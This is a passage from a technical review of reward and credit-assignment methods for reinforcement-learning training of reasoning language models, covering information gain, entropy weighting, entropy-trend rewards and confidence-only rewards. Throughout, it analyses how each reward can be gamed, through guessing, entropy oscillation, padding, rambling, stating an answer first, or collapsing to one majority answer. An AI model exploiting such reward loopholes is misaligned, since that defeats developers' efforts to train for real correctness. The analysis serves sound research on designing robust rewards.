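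Guessing does earn a positive reward on average if the program counts only increases in probability. The same guess then has an average probability gain of +0.20. Rewarding only new highs also encourages guessing, since a wrong guess brings no penalty. Negative gains discourage guessing, so they should count even though ignoring them filters out noise. A "dead zone" like the one in *IG-Search*, which discards gains that are too small to trust, is safer as long as it treats rises and falls alike.

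A second problem is that the reward depends on how the answer is worded. If the reference is "0.5" and the model has already found 1/2, converting the fraction to a decimal earns a gain without any progress on the question. A valid answer can also differ from the reference. Wang, Dai and colleagues found a training question that asked who wrote *Childhood*, a title that several authors have used. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who did write a book of that name, but the reference answer was a different author, and the turn got a gain of −0.81. They identify such ambiguous questions as the main reason why IGPO did worse than GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions. An outcome reward also penalizes the valid answer, but only once per response, while IGPO can penalize every search that leads to it.

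The masked baseline in P2S removes some of this effect because it subtracts the likelihood the text would have had anyway. Comparing the correct answer with the strongest wrong one would also help, since a change of format tends to raise the likelihood of both. Neither method helps when a valid answer is missing from the data. In that case, the program needs several reference answers, or has to sample forced answers and have a verifier judge them, which loses the advantage of using little compute.

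The third problem is that the model's miscalibration distorts the gains. Suppose the model starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question. It does a rough calculation and then gives 95% to whichever answer the calculation supports, although such calculations are right only 60% of the time. The step raises its accuracy from 50% to 60%, but the average log gain is $0.6\log(0.95/0.5) + 0.4\log(0.05/0.5) = -0.54$, so training discourages the calculation. If the model had given 60%, matching its accuracy, the average would have been +0.02. The probability form is much less sensitive to overconfidence, with an average gain of +0.09 for the model that gives 95%.

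The model's calibration also changes during training, so the same step can earn a different reward a few hundred updates later. IGPO and its successor *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) treat each gain as a fixed number when they compute the update. This prevents the model from raising its reward directly by adjusting the probabilities used to calculate it, but the reward for the same step can still change as training continues.

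*CIGPO* (2026) instead measures the gains with a frozen reference model, which many recipes already use for the KL penalty. *TIPS* (Xie et al., 2026) uses the change in a separate teacher model's log-likelihood as a potential-based reward. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised exact-match accuracy on seven sets of search questions by 11.8% relative to PPO.

As training changes how the model reasons, a frozen reference model may no longer score that reasoning accurately, much as PRIME's frozen scorer became less accurate. The risk is probably smaller for search agents, because most of the information gain comes from documents the model didn't write.

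## Using entropy to decide which tokens get credit

Policy entropy can be computed without the known answer that information-gain rewards require or the second network that process reward models require. Most entropy-based methods use the verifier to determine whether a response is good or bad, and use entropy only to determine how much each token counts.

### Uncertain tokens as decision points

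Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, which means the next token was practically certain. Only 20% were above 0.672, roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. Average entropy was highest for words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", which open a new line of thought, and lowest for word endings and fragments of code or formulas. But a word's entropy depends on its position. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*, found the same word stems at both high and low entropy.

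Wang and colleagues tested whether the uncertain tokens steer the reasoning by changing the sampling temperature separately for the uncertain 20% of tokens and for the rest. A higher temperature flattens the model's distribution over next tokens, and a lower one sharpens it. Lowering the temperature at uncertain tokens hurt accuracy more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at uncertain tokens worked much better than raising it at the others, because raising it at the others could turn the output into nonsense.

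They then updated models using only the uncertain 20% of tokens. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 61.4% to 64.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model, but only from 53.7% to 54.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Responses also became 24% to 61% longer. Training on only the confident 80% did much worse.

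An update changes the raw score of a sampled token in proportion to $A(1-p)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $p$ is the token's probability. If the model gave the token a probability of 99.9%, $A(1-p)$ is a thousandth of the advantage. Tokens the model is confident about make up most of the text, but ignoring them removes a much smaller share of the update.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical argument by showing that, on average, the information a token carries about the final outcome can't exceed the entropy at its position. This is only an upper limit. If a model gives "so" and "thus" equal probability, the entropy is 0.69 nats, yet the choice may not affect the answer. The limit also stops being useful above 0.69 nats, near the threshold that Wang and colleagues used, because a right-or-wrong outcome contains at most that much information.

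### Adding an entropy term to the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, give each token the advantage

$$A_t' = A_t + \min\!\left(\alpha H_t,\; \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right),$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\kappa = 2$ in their GRPO runs. The program treats $H_t$ as a fixed number, so no gradient directly pushes the model to become more uncertain. The cap ensures that the extra term never turns a penalty into a reward. At a token with an entropy of 0.69, an advantage of +1.73 becomes +2.01, and one of −0.58 becomes −0.30.

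With GRPO, the term raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 33.4% to 35.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 49.3% to 51.1% for its maths-specialised version. Liu, Liu and colleagues object that the term softens the penalty for wrong tokens, as the second example shows.

A more basic problem is that, below the cap, the term depends only on the prefix. Whichever token the model draws next gets the same bonus, so its effects on the different tokens' probabilities cancel on average. This leaves random noise and the effect of the cap, which allows a larger bonus for whichever outcome is rarer in the group. Such noise tends to make the model settle on one option by chance. That would fit the paper's finding that the model's entropy after 2,000 steps was 0.17 with the term and 0.34 without it, even though the term is meant to encourage exploration.

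### Weighting uncertain tokens more, whatever the outcome

He and colleagues strengthen both rewards and penalties at uncertain tokens. Their method, hindsight-aware policy optimization (HAPO), uses

$$A_t' = A_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(A_t)\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{H_t - \mu}{\sigma},\; -\frac{|A_t|}{\varphi},\; \frac{|A_t|}{\varphi}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of token entropy in the group, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 2$. With these settings no advantage changes by more than 10%. Training only on the uncertain 20% is a much stronger version of the same idea.

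He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only uncertain tokens or only confident ones. In correct responses, training on confident tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024 as training on uncertain tokens. In wrong responses, penalising only uncertain tokens led to higher accuracy than penalising only confident ones, and did so about 1.5 times as fast.

(Liu, Liu and colleagues also call their method HAPO. It scales advantages by entropy only for some tokens, depending on how far training has already moved their probabilities. It also changes sampling and clipping, so its lead of two to three points over DAPO can't be credited to the weighting alone.)

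### Reversing the weights when the answer is wrong

The alternative is to reinforce uncertain tokens in correct responses but penalise *confident* tokens in wrong ones. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, did this with group token policy optimization (GTPO). A caption in their paper describes the opposite treatment of wrong responses, but the formulas are clear. Token $t$ of response $i$ gets the reward

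$$1 + 0.1\,\frac{d_t\,H_{i,t}}{\sum_k H_{k,t}} \;\;\text{if correct},\qquad -1 - 0.1\,\frac{m_t\,/H_{i,t}}{\sum_k 1/H_{k,t}} \;\;\text{if wrong}.$$

Of the responses that are at least $t$ tokens long, $d_t$ are correct and $m_t$ are wrong, and each sum runs over one of these two groups. In a correct response, a token with average entropy gets a reward of 1.1, and a token with twice the average entropy gets 1.2.

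GTPO compares tokens that have the same position number in different responses, including responses to other questions. The 500th tokens of two unrelated solutions have little in common, so part of the weighting is arbitrary. GTPO also divides by entropy, which exaggerates tiny differences between the many tokens whose entropy is near zero. A token with an entropy of 0.0001 gets a hundred times the extra penalty of one with 0.01, though the model is practically certain of both. Still, on AIME 2025 a 32-billion-parameter model scored 26.9% with GTPO, 23.2% when trained on the most uncertain 20% of tokens, and 21.7% with DAPO.

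Yeo and colleagues made the reversal stronger and tested it more thoroughly in entropic advantage policy optimization (EAPO), published in September 2026. They motivate it with their resampling experiment, which covered correct responses as well as the wrong ones described earlier. For each of two models, they took 20 problems that the model solved in 6 to 14 of 32 attempts, and picked two correct and two wrong responses to each. In every response they chose two windows of 32 tokens at similar depths, one with high average entropy and one with low. The table shows how often the 64 continuations from just before each window succeeded:

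| Model | Original response | Cut before confident window | Cut before uncertain window | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Correct | 57.8% | 39.0% | −18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Wrong | 7.0% | 16.3% | +9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Correct | 62.5% | 41.8% | −20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Wrong | 3.2% | 15.9% | +12.7 |

Continuations that start before an uncertain window vary more in outcome than those that start before a confident one, whether the original response succeeded or failed. The model mostly repeats itself when it continues from before a confident window. Two such continuations shared their first 28 to 30 tokens on average, compared with 4 to 7 for an uncertain window. Yeo and colleagues conclude that training needs to reinforce success at uncertain points because the model may not repeat it, and to correct confident failures because they recur.

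The size of the difference for wrong responses is quite uncertain. Each row rests on only 40 responses, and in a follow-up with newly drawn wrong responses, continuations from before confident windows succeeded 15.9% and 10.5% of the time, well above the 7.0% and 3.2% in the table. Some of these responses could still be corrected, since inserting a cue such as "Wait, let me reconsider this step." raised success to 25.8% and 17.4%.

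### The EAPO formula on three tokens

EAPO first rescales entropy to run from 0 to 1, using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the batch:

$$h_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{H_t - Q_{10}}{Q_{90} - Q_{10}},\, 0,\, 1\right).$$

It then multiplies the response's advantage by a weight that averages 1 over the $T$ tokens of the response:

$$A_t' = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\text{sign}(A)\,h_t}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_u e^{\kappa\,\text{sign}(A)\,h_u}}.$$

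With the default $\kappa = \log 4$, the largest weight in a response can be at most four times the smallest.

Take a three-token response with entropies 0, 0.4 and 1.1, in a batch whose percentiles are 0 and 0.8. The rescaled entropies are 0, 0.5 and 1 (the last one clipped). If the response is correct, the exponentials are 1, 2 and 4, with a mean of 2.33. If it is wrong, they are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.58. With the advantages from a group in which one of four responses is correct, the tokens get:

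| Token | $h_t$ | Weight if correct | Advantage (+1.73 before) | Weight if wrong | Advantage (−0.58 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0 | 0.43 | +0.74 | 1.71 | −0.99 |
| In between | 0.5 | 0.86 | +1.48 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
| Uncertain | 1 | 1.71 | +2.97 | 0.43 | −0.25 |

In real responses, though, most tokens are confident. Suppose 10% of the tokens have $h = 1$ and the rest have $h = 0$. In a correct response, the uncertain tokens get a weight of 3.08 and the others 0.77. In a wrong one, the uncertain tokens get 0.27 and the others 1.08. The penalty on confident tokens rises by only 8%, and it barely changes most of their probabilities because they are close to 1. So this half of the method works mostly by reducing the penalty on uncertain tokens, although Yeo and colleagues describe it as correcting confident failure.

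When the surprise of the drawn token was used in place of entropy, reward began to fall after a few training steps and eventually reached zero. Yeo and colleagues suggest that high surprise doesn't always mean the model was uncertain, since even a confident model occasionally draws an unlikely token.

### Large gains on base models, small ones on trained models

Yeo and colleagues trained two base models, which had no earlier training in reasoning, and two models that were already strong reasoners. These are average accuracies over six maths benchmarks:

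| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.7% | 23.8% | 69.3% | 71.5% |
| GRPO | 24.5% | 26.8% | 70.4% | 73.3% |
| Added entropy term | 25.4% | 27.3% | 71.3% | 73.1% |
| HAPO | 24.0% | 26.8% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Uncertain 20% only | 24.5% | 29.7% | 70.2% | 73.7% |
| EAPO | 31.0% | 34.0% | 72.4% | 74.3% |

EAPO beat GRPO by 6.5 and 7.2 points on the base models, but by only 2.0 and 1.0 on the trained ones. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it led the strongest baseline, which uses a teacher with privileged information, by less than a point. Three training runs on Qwen3-4B-Base gave similar results, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the runs lasted only 100 rounds of 128 responses, so they may show that EAPO learns faster but not that it reaches a higher final score.

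The comparison with HAPO is also a little unfair as a test of direction, because HAPO adjusts advantages by a tenth at most and EAPO by far more. An ablation on the base models avoids this problem by keeping $\kappa$ fixed and changing only the direction of the weights:

| Correct responses: more weight on | Wrong responses: more weight on | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | All equally | 24.5% | 26.8% |
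| Uncertain tokens | All equally | 26.7% | 32.1% |
| All equally | Confident tokens | 26.1% | 30.6% |
| Uncertain tokens | Uncertain tokens | 25.4% | 29.8% |
| Uncertain tokens | Confident tokens | 31.0% | 34.0% |

Both halves of the reversal help. The best evidence is that reinforcing confident tokens in correct responses while penalising uncertain ones in wrong responses did worst, at 22.6% and 24.6%.

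### Entropy doesn't locate the mistake

He and colleagues found that penalties work best on uncertain tokens, and Yeo and colleagues found the opposite. Neither result shows which tokens were wrong. A model can be completely confident when it drops a minus sign, and uncertain about a choice that doesn't matter. On average, though, wrong responses are more uncertain. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared correct and wrong responses to the same questions for 12 trained models. The wrong responses had higher token entropy for every model, clearly so for 10. Because this comparison is between whole responses, it doesn't identify the wrong step.

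If blame meant loss of value, as it does for progress rewards, the resampling experiment would even favour He and colleagues, because a wrong response had more value left to lose before the uncertain window (a 16% chance of success) than before the confident one (3% to 7%). Yeo and colleagues say they don't treat entropy as a measure of whether a token is correct. They argue for light penalties as a way to keep alternatives open.

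The model in the earlier example opens half its responses with approach A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and half with B, which succeeds 20% of the time. Of all its responses, 30% are successes with A and 10% are successes with B, so reinforcing successes favours A by 20 percentage points. Another 20% are failures with A and 40% are failures with B, so penalising failures also favours A by 20 points. A method can weight either successes or failures more heavily, and the average update still favours A. Weights based on entropy and outcome therefore change how fast the model learns at a given position, but not, on average, which option it learns to prefer.

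The two papers disagree mainly about noise and side effects, which matter a lot when a group has only eight responses. One side effect, which Yeo and colleagues prove, is that penalising a token moves its probability mostly to alternatives that were already likely, and a heavier penalty concentrates the remaining probability more. Where the model is uncertain, this can eliminate options it has hardly tried. In the other paper, He and colleagues penalised one kind of token and trained on nothing else. Penalties on near-certain tokens change little, so it makes sense that penalising uncertain ones worked better in that test.

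Entropy is therefore safest for credit assignment when it multiplies an advantage whose sign comes from the verifier. None of these methods helps with silent groups, where even the added entropy term vanishes because its cap is zero.

### Entropy falls during ordinary training

Training on final answers makes a model more certain even when nothing in the reward mentions entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models from four families without a KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had already made 76% of their eventual gain. They fitted the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ with

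$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. The formula predicts a ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero, because a model with no uncertainty left stops improving.

The usual explanation starts from how an update changes entropy at one position. If $\Delta z$ is the change in each token's raw score, then to a first approximation

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi,\, \Delta z\big).$$

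So entropy falls when an update makes likely tokens more likely or unlikely tokens less likely. Yu and colleagues tested this approximation between successive checkpoints, and it correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell in 42 of 44 cases.

Clipping also contributes to the fall in entropy. A common setting removes any benefit from raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one batch, so a likely token can go from 0.80 to 0.96 but an unlikely one only from 0.010 to 0.012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the upper limit lowers entropy even when rewards are random, while the lower limit raises it. DAPO uses a looser upper limit to keep entropy from falling. In an ablation by Cheng and colleagues, entropy ended at 0.34 with the looser limit and at 0.03 without it.

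Cui, Zhang and colleagues propose either dropping the updates for the few tokens with the highest covariance (Clip-Cov) or adding a KL penalty on those tokens (KL-Cov). *Recipe*, which documents these methods in the verl training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

The fitted curve doesn't always hold, though. Yu and colleagues trained two models with six methods each, and entropy didn't predict which method would be most accurate. One of the six, a different method also called GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500, against 71.8% with GRPO. The loss of variety showed when the models got 64 attempts per problem. The GTPO model solved 89.6% of the problems at least once, and the GRPO model solved 93.0%. These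 are single runs, but they suggest that low entropy does more harm when a model gets many attempts than when it gets one.

Preventing entropy loss doesn't guarantee stable training either. In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% accuracy on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses ran to the token limit and almost never reached a boxed answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on this kind of training, describes a Clip-Cov run in which response length collapsed after early gains, and a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

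### When an entropy bonus produces nonsense

The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is to add an entropy bonus, $\beta \sum_t H_t$, to the training objective. The gradient flows through the entropy term, so the model learns to be less certain at every token, including those in the middle of a word.

The easiest way for a language model to raise entropy is to spread a little probability over irrelevant tokens. Suppose the model is certain of the next token and moves 1% of the probability evenly to 100,000 irrelevant ones. The entropy at that position rises from 0 to about 0.17. Five such positions yield more entropy than one real choice between two good approaches, and a typical response has many more certain positions than real choices. But the model now writes an irrelevant token at about one in every hundred such positions, and each one becomes part of the prefix for everything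 that follows. If the program instead gives entropy as a reward summed over the response, the model can also collect more of it by rambling.

Wang and colleagues argue against a uniform bonus for this reason, citing their temperature test, in which more randomness at the confident tokens led to nonsense. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, entropy spiked suddenly after step 1,500 in a GRPO run with an ordinary entropy bonus. The run still averaged 34.3% accuracy on their four benchmarks, slightly above plain GRPO's 33.4%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a less crude baseline that adjusts the size of the bonus during training to keep entropy above a chosen floor. The bonus still applies to certain and uncertain tokens alike.

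## Rewarding falling entropy and confidence

Some rewards encourage a model to grow more certain as its reasoning chain goes on, the opposite of an entropy bonus, which rewards uncertainty. Some of these are given only if the final answer is correct. Others use the model's confidence as the entire reward, without checking against correct answers. Models trained on confidence alone often improve at first and then become confidently wrong.

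The idea rests on a correlation. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured five models' entropy on maths solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. The change in entropy over a single step distinguished correct steps from wrong ones barely better than chance. Whole solutions differed more, with entropy falling further over correct ones and ending lower, though less clearly for two Qwen3 models. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in responses to AIME problems. However, both comparisons pool different questions, and correct solutions come more often from easy questions, where a model has less to be unsure about. The pattern therefore doesn't show that falling entropy makes a chain of reasoning better.

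### Paying for every drop rewards oscillation

Suppose the entropy at six points in a chain is 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and in another chain it is 1.2, 0.2, 1.2, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.2. A reward that adds up the drops and ignores the rises gives the first chain 1.0 and the second 3.0, although both start at 1.2 and end at 0.2. A model can therefore earn more by repeatedly raising and lowering its entropy than by lowering it steadily.

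If rises count as negative, both chains earn 1.0. The intermediate values cancel, as they do for any potential, so oscillating neither increases nor decreases the model's total reward.

ERR+, published in August 2026, does pay for drops only. It measures entropy at every token $t$ of a chain of $T$ tokens and computes

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max(H_{t-1} - H_t - \epsilon,\; 0)}{\log(T+1)}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.01.$$

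A correct response earns $1 + 0.3\,\text{ERR}$, capped at 1.5. A wrong response earns 0.1 if the program can read its answer, and never gets the ERR bonus.

Dividing by the logarithm of the length does little to stop oscillation from raising the score. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the steady chain scores 0.51 and the oscillating one 1.54. If the oscillation continues for 100 tokens, the score rises to 10.8. Dividing by the length itself would keep the oscillating chain's score at 0.5 regardless of length, but that is still higher than the steady chain's 0.17.

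The cap removes the incentive, but at the published settings it also seems to remove the bonus's other effects. Before training, the chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K contained 6.5 drops of more than 0.5 per 100 tokens. At that rate, these drops alone would bring a correct chain to the cap after about 300 tokens, and the model's responses averaged 2,076 tokens. Nearly every correct response should therefore earn exactly 1.5, which makes the reward an ordinary outcome reward.

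One of the paper's results doesn't fit this. Average accuracy was 53.3% when the divisor was the square root of the length and 68.4% when it was the logarithm. But after the first phase of training, the drops in the average chain totalled 281, enough to reach the cap with either divisor, so the two runs should have had about the same accuracy. The code may differ from the paper's description.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that their model hadn't learned to oscillate, for two reasons. First, total entropy rises stayed about equal to total drops. But this is true of any long chain, because the two totals differ only by the gap between the first and last entropy. Second, entropy changed direction 610 times per chain after training, compared with 1,013 under GRPO. But responses also shortened from 2,281 tokens to 1,324, so the rate rose slightly, from 44 to 46 changes per 100 tokens. Large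 drops became more than twice as frequent, at one every seven tokens, which seems too often to fit the paper's interpretation that each one marks a resolved sub-problem. This evidence doesn't show that the model learned to oscillate, but it doesn't rule it out either.

### Momentum and suffix maxima

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, count rises as well as drops, but add a memory. They cut the chain at blank lines and keep a running trend $S_t$, which starts at zero:

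$$S_t = 0.9\,S_{t-1} + (H_{t-1} - H_t), \qquad R_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} S_t.$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution after step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. A wrong response gets a reward of −1, and a correct one gets $1 + \lambda R_{\text{entropy}}$. The steady chain in the example now scores 2.63 and the oscillating one 2.47. A chain that falls to 0.2 after its first step and stays there scores 4.10.

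Rearranging the sum makes the incentives easier to see:

$$R_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} 0.9^{\,T-t}\,(H_1 - H_t).$$

ETR compares every later step with the first one and gives the most weight to the end of the chain. A step 50 places before the end has a weight of 0.005, so oscillation early in a long chain barely lowers the reward. The model can also raise its reward by making its first step more uncertain. Using the bare question as the starting point would prevent this, as it would for TACO's mid-response measurement.

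The formula doesn't support Xiong and colleagues' argument that the reward makes a model stop once it is confident. If entropy has fallen by 1.0 and stays low, the reward is 1 after one such step, 4.10 after five, and approaches 10 as the model keeps writing. The chains still got much shorter in training, probably because entropy in the starting models tended to stay level or rise along the chain. When later steps are more uncertain than the first, each extra step lowers the reward.

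InfoDensity uses the highest entropy still to come. During training it cuts the chain into pieces of 50 tokens, averages the entropy within each piece, and scores the chain by

$$R_{\text{quality}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T\log 20}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(H_t, H_{t+1}, \dots, H_T).$$

The program computes entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, so the largest possible value is $\log 20$. In the oscillating chain, the maximum stays at 1.2 until the last piece, so an early drop does not raise the score if the uncertainty returns. The oscillating chain scores 0.66 and the steady chain scores 0.77.

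The suffix maximum heavily penalizes uncertainty late in the chain. If one piece in a chain of 50 has an entropy of 1.2 and the rest have 0.2, the score is 0.93 when the uncertain piece comes first and 0.60 when it comes last. A model that reconsiders its answer just before finishing therefore loses about a third of its reward, even if the check was worth making.

Padding can still raise this score, because repeated text has very low entropy. If the steady chain continues for six more pieces at an entropy of 0.2, its score rises from 0.77 to 0.85. To counter this, InfoDensity multiplies the score by $e^{-0.05z}$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than its group's average. Each standard deviation lowers the score by about 5%, while the padding in this example raises it by 11%. A wrong response scores 0 whatever its entropy.

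PEAR, which Huang, Lu and Zhang published in 2025, rewards low entropy rather than falling entropy. According to Wei and colleagues, it averages entropy separately over the chain and the final answer, and rewards a low average in the chain. Both chains in the example average 0.7, so PEAR's chain term gives both the same reward. It is unclear from Wei and colleagues' description whether a wrong answer can earn PEAR's bonus.

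For the three methods that require a correct answer, the bonus matters most on easy questions, because the entropy term alone determines the advantages when every response in a group is correct. A group with only wrong responses provides no training signal.

The requirement also doesn't guarantee that a correct response outscores a wrong one. InfoDensity and ERR+ do guarantee this, but ETR doesn't, because its bonus can be negative and has no lower limit. If $\lambda$ were 0.2, a long correct chain whose later steps were all 1.0 more uncertain than its first would score about −1, the same as a wrong answer.

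### Accuracy and length after training

Wei and colleagues compared three of the methods on two sets of competition maths, the easier MATH-500 and a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows average accuracy and response length:

| Model | Before training | PEAR | ETR | InfoDensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.5%, 11,100 | 46.2%, 8,800 | 47.5%, 8,300 | 50.8%, 7,500 |
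| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.1%, 8,500 | 69.8%, 5,100 | 68.0%, 2,800 | 72.2%, 4,500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0%, 8,900 | 74.6%, 7,600 | 79.1%, 5,100 | 78.1%, 4,200 |

Much of the gain came from finishing within the tests' limit of 16,384 tokens, which the untrained models often hit. After training with InfoDensity, the smallest model correctly answered 28% of the questions it had previously got wrong. In almost all of these, the untrained model had hit the limit without giving an answer. The trained model solved these questions in 2,700 tokens on average. It also got 8% of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training.

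The main comparisons in the InfoDensity and ETR papers leave out plain GRPO, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the entropy term. The closest substitute is an ablation by Xiong and colleagues that used signed changes without momentum. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 58.1% to 63.4%, but responses stayed long. Adding momentum raised accuracy to 68.0% with far fewer tokens. Momentum therefore probably helped, although each method was run only once and a single AIME problem changes the four-test average by 0.8 points.

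Training with InfoDensity can also collapse if the length factor is too strong. With a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.05, responses became very short and validation accuracy ended near 37%, compared with 57% to 60% at the milder settings.

Jiang and colleagues did include GRPO. They trained on GSM8K in two phases, the first with the bonus for drops and the second with a reward for brevity relative to the other responses in the group:

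$$\lambda_i = \tanh(-0.5\,z_i).$$

In the second phase a correct response earns $1 + 0.3\lambda_i$, which is 1.14 if it is one standard deviation shorter than average and 0.86 if it is one longer. A wrong response loses reward for being long but gains nothing for being short. The averages below cover five tests:

| Model | GRPO | PEAR | ERR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.2%, 7,240 | 63.6%, 6,621 | 68.4%, 5,450 |
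| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.4%, 5,509 | 80.0%, 4,360 | 82.5%, 4,495 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.8%, 5,687 | 78.2%, 4,492 | 84.2%, 5,193 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7%, 6,269 | 77.2%, 5,418 | 84.0%, 5,651 |

The ERR+ token averages given here for the two Qwen3 models are calculated from the paper's figures for the individual tests, and the averages printed in the paper are lower. The 68.4% for the smallest model is the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1%. That model scored 62.9% with the second phase alone and 62.6% with both rewards at once. If the capped bonus was nearly constant, these results may mean only that training for correct answers first and brevity afterwards works better.

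The two sets of experiments produced opposite results for PEAR. With Qwen3-4B, Xiong and colleagues found that PEAR raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 70.0%, while Jiang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 33.3%. The most likely cause is the training data. Xiong and colleagues trained on hard problems, while Jiang and colleagues used grade-school problems, where a model can be certain throughout and still be right. A model that learns to stay certain on such problems may then fail on competition problems.

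### Training on confidence alone

If a model's confidence is correlated with correctness, a developer might use it to train the model without correct answers to check against. In 2025 several groups tried this in three main ways. Intuitor rewards *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform over the vocabulary. Entropy minimisation trains the model directly to be less uncertain. Majority methods such as TTRL sample many responses to a question and give a reward of 1 to those that reach the most common answer.

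*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument for entropy minimisation, which is that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and errs mainly because it is uncertain which tokens to pick. The survey also cites evidence that even spurious rewards improve mathematical reasoning in some models, because training brings out patterns the model already had. An early gain from a confidence reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward measures correctness.

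Early gains from the majority reward can match those from true answers. In June 2025, Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared the two on MATH-500 in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 63.6% to 67.8% with the majority reward and to 67.4% with GRPO and true answers. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 47.0% to 51.0% and 51.8%, respectively. The Qwen model's performance collapsed when they kept training it with the majority reward.

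Rewarding the entropy trend can also do harm if the reward doesn't require a correct answer. When Xiong and colleagues removed the correctness requirement from ETR, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH-500 shrank from 4,200 tokens to 700, and its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 78.6%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3%. Accuracy on the science questions rose from 24.2% to 29.8%, probably because the model now finished its responses.

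### A majority reward makes the model repeat its favourite answer

Zhang and colleagues proved that a majority reward drives a model towards whichever answer it already gives most often. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote, every response that reaches it gets a reward of 1, and the update makes that answer more likely. This repeats until the wrong answer's probability approaches 1, and accuracy on the question falls from 40% towards zero. If the two percentages were swapped, accuracy would rise from 45% towards 100%.

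The proof treats each question separately, assumes that the KL penalty is negligible, and takes the winner of the vote to be the model's most probable answer, though a small sample can produce a different winner. It also concludes that the probability of that answer reaches 1 because it keeps rising and can't exceed 1, but a rising quantity can level off sooner. The conclusion still holds in the simplified setting, because the gradient is zero only when the probability is 0 or 1.

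The same mechanism explains the early improvement. A model's most common answer is usually right more often than a single sample. If the training worked perfectly on each question, the model's single-answer accuracy would rise to that of its majority vote and stop there. The Qwen result roughly fits this. A vote over just four samples scored 66.2% before training, and the trained model scored 67.8%.

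In practice, the model uses the same weights for every question, so it can do worse than its original vote. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model earns full reward by answering "0" to every problem. This state is also hard to leave, because a group whose responses all agree provides no training signal.

After each reasoning step, their own method, CoVo, measures which of the sampled final answers the model assigns the highest probability. It rewards responses whose own answer is the most likely after most steps, and is meant to penalise those in which another answer is still more likely late in the chain. This resembles information gain, except that the target is the model's answer instead of the known one. With CoVo, the same Qwen model reached 68.2% on MATH-500, and the rewards stayed more accurate during training than those from majority voting.

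However, a model can exploit CoVo by stating its answer in the first line. It will then probably favour that answer at every later step, whether or not it is correct, and get nearly the full score. The penalty for late changes is also weaker than intended. The formula represents each response as a vector whose length is the share of steps at which its answer leads and whose angle is the lateness of the last change. It then averages the vectors of all responses with the same answer. If the last change comes equally late in all of them, the vectors point the same way and the lateness has no effect.

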